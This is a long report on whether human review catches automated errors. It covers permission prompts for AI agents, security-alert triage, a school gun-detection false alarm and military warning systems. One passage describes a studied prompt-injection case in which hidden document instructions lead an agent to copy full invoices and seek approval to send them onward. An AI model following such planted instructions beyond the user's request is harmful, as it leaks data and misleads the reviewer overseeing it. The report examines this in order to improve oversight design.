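An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and let 116 through. People caught only six of those 116, so using both checks would have raised the total blocked to 943. At their usual rate of 13.6%, people would have caught about 16, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

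Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the results support its decision to make the automatic check the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about. People protecting their own systems would probably do better, though they seem unlikely to catch nearly everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

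Badly designed approval requests make people more likely to approve out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80, an agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that vendors shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

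### What the reviewer should see, and when

For costly decisions, the reviewer should make a judgment before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Bono's trial shows how much a visible verdict can matter. On a payment-server alert, the retailer's analyst would read the records and enter a probability of attack before the screen showed the software's verdict. If the two disagreed, the analyst would have to find out why before closing the alert.

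The retailer also has to hide other clues to the verdict, such as a red label or a place at the top of the queue, because analysts will soon learn what they mean. The software can still put payment-server alerts first, as long as it ranks them by server and not by verdict.

Hiding the verdict increased the time spent on each harmless email by a third in Bono's trial, so it isn't worth doing for every laptop. It also doesn't help an analyst who sees only evidence that the software selected.

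Asking for a probability is more useful than asking for a yes or no. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people judge blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. When people answered yes or no, the combined judgment of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected using images with known answers, first for each person and then for the group. The combined judgment then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. The group correction mattered most. Without it, about 75% of the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. The retailer can likewise check whether alerts its analysts rate as 20% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks 20% of the time.

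An approval request should show the effect of the action, the evidence for it and what is missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

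Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
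| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information made a large difference but doubled the review time. The further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. Organising the facts made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests on each of the two fullest screens.

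Hossain and colleagues also recommend linking each statement to the records behind it and showing missing evidence as missing. The links matter because, according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance unless people can check them easily. For the payment server, a good request would state that isolation will stop card payments in every shop, link to the two login records, and show that the network log stopped arriving at 1:15. A request that reads only "Isolate host PAY-01? 94% confidence" omits all of these details.

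### Test cases, workload and the power to refuse

Airport security systems in many countries add fake weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, then immediately tell the screener which ones were fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version, in which students searched for a letter T that appeared among similar shapes in 10% of the images. The students missed fewer Ts when the test included 50 extra images that contained one and they were told the answer afterwards. False alarms stayed rare. In earlier research, several more obvious remedies, including a forced delay before answering, had failed to remove the tendency to miss rare targets.

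Test cases have to resemble real threats. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. If an organisation plants only crude phishing emails, its reviewers will probably improve mainly at finding crude ones. Test cases can also make people too suspicious. In the blood-cell experiment, raising the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

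The retailer could plant four test cases a night. At six minutes each, they would take 24 minutes of the analyst's time, and 25 nights would provide 100 results. If analysts caught 80 of the 100, their true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The retailer could use that range in place of the assumed 90%. Some cases should be attacks labeled benign and others harmless activity labeled malicious, because an analyst who called every case malicious would pass a test made only of attacks. The system must intercept any response to a test so that nobody shuts down a real server, and one person on each shift should know which cases are planted.

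The number of requests should also be limited. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the fifty-first request gets much less attention than the first. If 55 of the 60 requests in a shift concern temporary files on laptops, the retailer should let the software handle those without review and reserve the analyst's attention for the other five. Small improvements in software can also greatly reduce the amount of review needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. A buyer should ask how much review a product needs as well as how accurate it is.

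Analysts should spend part of the time saved on practice, for example by investigating a few alerts from start to finish every week without the software's help. The hidden rechecks already provide this practice, so the same hour of work can find missed attacks and maintain the skill Bainbridge worried about.

The reviewer also needs the time and the power to say no. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a form and a call to a manager, tired people will approve. The reviewer should be able to refuse as easily as approve, ask for another record, or keep the 15-minute block in place while deciding. Managers should judge the decision by what the reviewer could have known at the time. If they reprimand reviewers for every delay that turns out to be unnecessary, reviewers will stop delaying even when they should.

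The retailer can then measure whether review is working by counting the verdicts that people changed and checking how many of those changes were right. The override rate alone is a poor substitute, since it can be low either because the software is good or because nobody is checking. In the 1,000-email example, the visible recheck corrects 13 verdicts and makes 120 correct ones wrong. That can still be worthwhile if misses do enough damage, but the retailer can't tell just by requiring a human to review every verdict.

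### What the law requires

The main legal duty of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. An amending law postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation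 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Much of the software in a security operations centre may never fall under Article 14. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components used only for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. For example, the European Commission puts AI that monitors an energy network for cyberattacks outside the high-risk category, though cameras and radar that protect the physical site are inside it. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't apply to the retailer's alert software, even though the software's mistakes could stop payments in every shop.

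The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. The rule protects people from false identification, but it also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the two together will confirm only 1% of the false matches but reject 19% of the true ones. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, much of that protection may disappear.

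The duty to help people remain aware of automation bias looks weak. Bono told the analysts who saw the AI's verdicts that 5% of its benign verdicts were wrong, the exact rate in their queues. They still missed 46% of the attacks the AI had wrongly marked benign. Awareness is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says traditional compliance testing can't easily assess this kind of requirement. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

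Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and makes a more basic criticism, that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because they legitimise faulty systems by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, and they shift responsibility from the officials and companies who chose the system to the person operating it.

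Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than let the machine decide alone. The public would be able to review both before the system went into use. This is slow and expensive for a government programme but much easier for a security team, which can plant a hundred wrong verdicts in a month and count how many its analysts catch. Under such a standard, Anthropic's experiment would rule out permission prompts as the only safeguard against a dangerous command. Bono's trial would rule out relying on analysts to catch missed attacks after showing them the AI's benign verdict.

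## Gun detection in schools

A reviewer can make the right decision quickly and still not prevent harm. On 20 October 2025, software flagged a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Within two minutes, three officials had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of crisps.

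### The alert at Kenwood

The software, from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

The district had settled on paper who decides next. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its central safety office validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes". The district gives this timeline:

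| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

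The student, Taki Allen, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen describes about eight police cars and officers pointing guns. The four later sued. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports their allegation that officers forced all of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

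### Why the cancellation stopped nobody

The reviewers' verdict determined only whether the safety office called the police. Anyone else who had the picture could still call them. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police, according to The Baltimore Banner.

With that many recipients, even a very rare mistake will happen eventually. *The Banner* reports that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. Suppose there were 4,000, and for each alert, each of the dozen recipients who weren't reviewing it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it to the police after it was canceled. The district should then expect about five mistaken police calls.

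The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone to see the student's hand could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The students' complaint, however, alleges that the principal took no steps to check whether the alert was still active, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026).

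Whichever account is right, the principal's reaction was predictable, because ignoring a picture of a possible gun risks a massacre, while a principal who reports it expects at worst an embarrassing police visit. Designers of a safe system have to assume that some recipients will report any image they receive.

The principal also may not have known that the decision was someone else's to make. Administrators are supposed to deal directly with the central safety staff, but a district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by going to the school resource officer. The Baltimore Banner reports that the spokesperson later issued a clarification. The inspector general couldn't verify that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance records.

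The police also had the correct verdict, because one of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department. Its officers still set out for the school more than ten minutes later. They were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, a description that mentions neither the software nor the cancellation.

### Did the system work as designed?

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company expressed regret and stressed that its product identifies possible threats and passes them to people. The district also said at first that Omnilert was working as intended.

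This defence of the detector is fair, because a detector that must not miss a gun will flag many harmless objects, and people are there to dismiss them. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to an object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Omnilert says the image closely resembled a gun. An officer showed Allen the picture, and Allen told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of crisps.

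It is a poor defence of the whole system, because the notification was part of the product and its format made the cancellation easy to miss. Omnilert's reviewers had also let the image through, although the district's reviewers dismissed it almost at once.

The company and the students disagree about how often the software is wrong. According to the inspector general's figures, reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 reached the district and fewer than one needed police. But an alert can be useful even if it doesn't require police, and some concerned replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. The students therefore overstate the error rate when they claim in their complaint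 that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives.

The complaint also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If other forwarded alerts had similar scores, the scores were a very poor guide to whether police should respond.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does almost no harm if the reviewers dismiss it. If three people each spend two minutes on every alert, 4,000 alerts over two years take the district 400 working hours, which is a small amount of work for a chance to find a gun before anyone fires it.

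The harm increases steeply once officers arrive, and students suffer most of it. About a month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped the group. Allen's grandmother, whose first child died of a shotgun wound, couldn't talk about it without crying. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the teenagers for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

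How police respond on arrival also matters. Hoodline (2025), citing the television station WBAL, reports that a later Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, in the same county. They searched the premises and found no weapon, but students had to move elsewhere during the search. This response was disruptive but much less dangerous than pointing guns at teenagers.

Giving the software more authority would have made things worse. Omnilert advertises automatic responses that include locking doors and notifying the police. If the software had called the police about every alert that reached the district, at least 3,960 of 4,000 calls would have been unnecessary. Automatic locking is harder to judge. Staff can unlock a door in seconds, and 4,000 alerts in two years across 165 schools is about one a month at each school, which might be tolerable. But a locked door can also trap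 students outside with a gunman, so a district should work out what would happen at each entrance before allowing automatic locking.

The same figures are a reason to prefer central reviewers to principals. The central office would get plenty of practice at judging alerts because it would see five or six a day, while a principal would see about one a month.

### The dispute about bias

Allen and the three friends are Black, and the inspector general received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The investigation concluded that the software "did not show any bias", since it analyses objects and not a person's race or gender.

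Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule this out. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if fewer of its training images showed dark hands holding objects. A better test would compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races in front of the same cameras. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no finding about the software can settle because it concerns a person's decision.

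### Making a cancellation binding

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025.

Sending alerts to fewer people is probably the most useful of these measures. Training helps less because it relies on a frightened person remembering a rule about an event that happens once a month. The inspector general also noted that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, and better-trained principals wouldn't change that.

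The students' lawyers propose changes that would work even if a principal made the same mistake again. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the principal contacted the resource officer 11 minutes after the alert was cancelled, so a dispatcher who checked would have found the cancellation.

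The lawyers represent one side in a lawsuit, but this proposal follows directly from the timeline. A person's refusal has no effect if the action can go ahead anyway. The retailer from the earlier sections would have the same weakness if its analyst refused to isolate the payment server but a shop manager who still had the first warning on a phone could ask the network team to unplug the server.

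A cancellation can be wrong, and a strict rule could then block a call about a real gun. The lawyers would let the designated reviewers override a cancellation if they agree. Requiring their agreement is reasonable when the caller has only the picture the reviewers have already seen, because the caller adds no evidence. But if the caller has seen a gun in person, a dispatcher should send help without asking the reviewers' permission.

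The district could test all this in an afternoon. Staff would issue a practice alert and cancel it, and a principal who had missed the cancellation would forward the picture to the resource officer. The test passes if the dispatcher, who knows that drills happen but not when, stops the call. In a second drill, the district should send out a patrol car before canceling the alert and measure how long the cancellation takes to reach the officers in the car.

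### The students' lawsuit

The four filed their suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. They allege unlawful stops and searches by the police and negligence by the company. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district had a protocol for cancelling false alerts, and its staff followed it in two minutes. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) makes the stronger version of this claim, that there was no adequate safeguard to stop a cancelled alert from bringing police.

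The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar products until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert, the police and the schools declined to comment. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the students win, the institutions that chose the design will bear some of the consequences, which have so far fallen on the teenagers.

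### A gun the software allegedly missed

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old student Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then died of a self-inflicted wound. The school had Omnilert's software. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the software was running but didn't identify the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how visible the weapon is. These claims are also unproven.

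If they are true, nobody at Antioch had a decision to make. A reviewer can cancel a false alert but can't validate one that never arrives, so changing who decides what to do after an alert would not have helped. The error led to a death, and the people it harmed had no say in where the cameras went or how sensitive the software was.

Whether a different setting would have helped depends on why the software missed the gun. If no camera had a clear view, the school needed another kind of protection, such as searches at the door. If a camera showed the gun but the software scored it below the threshold, a lower threshold might have sent the image to a reviewer in time, though it would also have produced more false alarms. A school can tolerate those if each takes six minutes of staff time, but not if some of them bring armed officers to harmless students. Reliably cancelling false alarms therefore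 also protects against missed guns, because it lets a school run a more sensitive detector.

### Successes without details

Baltimore County defends keeping Omnilert on the grounds that it sometimes works. In the district's October 2025 statement, county councilman Julian Jones says the schools and police shared examples in which the system provided information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the statement doesn't describe any of them.

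The inspector general's figures imply that there were fewer than 40 such cases in two years, since fewer than 1% of 4,000 alerts needed police. The district's contract costs $2.6 million over three years, or more than $43,000 for each alert that needed police. That would be a good price if even one of those alerts prevented a shooting, but a high one if most concerned toy guns that a teacher would have noticed anyway. To judge this, the public would need the district to publish what the police found each time, along with any guns that staff found in areas covered by the cameras when there had been no alert.

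The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year statewide study of ways to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and report them rapidly to the police. Faster reporting would help in a real attack, but it would also leave less time to cancel a false alarm. The study's published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so parents won't be able to use them to judge their own children's schools.

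### A detector that never got authority

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania found weaknesses in its weapons detector before relying on it. It was one of several schools that agreed to help train Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns associated with concealed weapons. The system often confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

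The school had hoped Wi-AI would reach 95% accuracy, at which point it could have become the main security system. The superintendent said it was "not near 95%", and the school switched it off in 2026. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed conditions there and said the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

The school kept using its walk-through detector, so it didn't depend on the new system to keep weapons out. The errors seem to have mostly wasted staff time, and the district will get its money back because the programme never fully launched. But students supplied training data for a product that didn't work, and they would have been harmed far more if the school had connected the alerts to the police from the first day.

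The 95% target was itself too low. If it meant wrongly flagging 5% of students without weapons, a school of 1,000 would get about 50 false alarms every morning. Staff would either search 50 bags before the first lesson or start letting flagged students in without a search. Before the next trial, a school should set a maximum number of false alarms a day, based on how many its staff can investigate, and a minimum share of planted test weapons that the detector must find.

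## Air defence and missile warning

The reviewers at Kenwood had pictures of the supposed gun and dismissed it in two minutes. Military crews who watch for missiles and hostile aircraft often have only a symbol on a screen, and their mistakes can kill hundreds of people or start a war. Official inquiries describe some crews who caught a machine's mistake and others who acted on one. In 1988, however, an American crew shot down an airliner that their ship's computers were tracking correctly.

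### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the US and Canada, watches for missiles heading towards the continent. In 1980 it relied on satellites that detected the heat of rocket motors and on ground radars that tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two US senators who investigated NORAD's false alarms for the Senate, describes this double check as critical for judging ambiguous data. A missile launched from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine sooner.

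An alarm could lead to three kinds of conference. In the first, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third would include the president, but nobody had ever called one. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and only four alarms led to the second kind.

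On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The tape simulated a large Soviet attack, so the pattern on the screen gave officers little reason to doubt the warning, but the radar sites weren't detecting any missiles. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly calm, which made people sceptical from the start. In a crisis they might have taken longer to dismiss the alarm.

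Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that they took three minutes, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives six and reports that ten fighters took off and missile bases went on low-level alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

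The next false alarm was less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, screens at the Pentagon's command post also showed missiles launched from submarines.

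Hart and Goldwater write that the officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different things. The cause was a failed chip, which Air & Space Forces Magazine prices at 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

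Soon after the first warning, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The senators defend this order because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and the crews could switch the engines off again. Sending the bombers to attack would have required many more steps under senior civilian and military leaders. The retailer's 15-minute block is also a quick precaution that can be reversed.

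The Pentagon's duty officer called the second kind of conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But one routine step in such a conference was to prepare the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. As at Kenwood, an action already under way went ahead despite a correct assessment.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault and produced another false attack warning. Bomber crews started their engines again. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says that staff had changed the software after 3 June to recognise a repeat, but the change didn't immediately identify the new error.

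NORAD then changed the format of its line-check message and installed a screen that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The comparison makes false alarms less disruptive but uses up some of the time bombers would need to escape a real attack. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

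After the officers had decided the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they looked for the cause. Senators Hart and Goldwater also ask whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, a problem that can be easy to miss because the incident ended safely.

### What Stanislav Petrov could decide

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then more, five in all. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

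Petrov had little other evidence. The satellites had joined the warning system only that year, and he didn't fully trust them. He also believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only about 15, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

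Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. This was sensible, but it would have misled him if the launch had been accidental or a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership. He made a good guess under pressure, and it was correct.

Popular accounts give Petrov much more power than specialist accounts do. BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate and that Petrov decided not to report the alarm. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) says that he did report to the next command centre and said the alarm was false. The alarm may also have gone up the chain automatically. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff was already calling to ask for more information.

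At least three command centres ranked above Petrov's (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022). If the General Staff had accepted the alarm, its duty officer would have called the country's political and military leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

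Petrov couldn't launch anything and probably couldn't keep the alarm from others. He could tell them it was false, which took courage in a system whose designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment. He later believed that investigators had looked for a scapegoat. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite as a backup, with a different viewing angle so that sunlight couldn't cause false alarms in both at once.

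This correction to the popular story comes mostly from one researcher, Pavel Podvig, who also wrote the 2022 account. He acknowledges that the Soviet record consists largely of memoirs and interviews. In 2022 he called it certain that someone else would have recognised the alarm as false, but the sources seem too thin for certainty. The claim that nobody would have launched on a satellite alarm alone is stronger, because it follows from how the Soviet Union had organised its forces. Podvig also says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command in the tense autumn of 1983 would have been dangerous even without a missile launch.

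### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide, whereas officers in the nuclear cases had a few minutes and could wait for other sensors. Patriot uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and launches interceptor missiles at them. Its mission in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

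Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

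The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It lists several reasons why those rules and the crew's equipment led them to a wrong answer:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq, so it was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.
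- The aircraft's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery didn't have the codes for a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was flying.
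- Instructors had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training didn't focus on recognising false alarms.

The missing reply to the identification query would have been strong evidence that the aircraft was hostile only if the equipment at both ends was working.

A person decided to fire, but the crew had no independent evidence and could do little more than accept the system's classification. The British inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked their own lives, and nothing in their training suggested that this kind of symbol might represent a friendly aircraft.

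On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board's summary indicates that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The summary gives much less detail about the crew's decision, so the British inquiry is better evidence of what a crew faced.

The board describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq didn't mount. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those flights, so it avoided this mistake on more than 99.99% of them. Yet the two aircraft made up 18% of everything Patriot engaged, a share that the US Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Both figures can be true because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, the same base-rate effect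 seen in alerts about rare computer attacks.

The board recommended more control by operators, with new software, screens and training to support it. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted identification system, because the system had performed badly in exercises for years. The British recommended that every aircraft test its identification system with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. By May 2004 they were carrying out their recommendations.

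Giving operators more control isn't enough on its own to prevent mistaken firings. A crew with more freedom to decide would probably still have fired if it had seen the same symbol, had the same minute to decide and had the same broken radio links. Operators also need practice tracking aircraft. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that some of the necessary skills had atrophied after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

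Slowing Patriot down would also create risks. In 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting a missile that killed 28 Americans, according to a congressional audit quoted by The Register (2004). In 2003 the system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did damage. A procedure that made crews stop and check every target might have let one through. The British proposal to define anti-radiation missiles more narrowly avoids much of this trade-off, because it would remove false alarms without adding a delay.

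### Iran Air Flight 655

Errors like those in the Patriot cases can also happen when a person decides and the machine only advises, which was roughly the arrangement on the American cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988. Its Aegis system tracked aircraft, but the crew had to identify them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

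The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what its crew remembered. The tapes show an aircraft inside its assigned air corridor, transmitting a code from the series that civilian flights use, and climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

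The first mistake came within about three minutes of take-off, when an operator saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s and reported the airliner as a possible F-14. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still querying the airfield after the airliner had left it. The ship's main system never recorded the code. But another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, and most of the crew then treated the identification as settled. One officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

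The ship also sent repeated radio warnings, and the crew took the aircraft's failure to answer as a sign of hostility. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. They also found that the standard warnings didn't make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing, and recommended including the aircraft's code so that its pilot would know the warning was meant for them.

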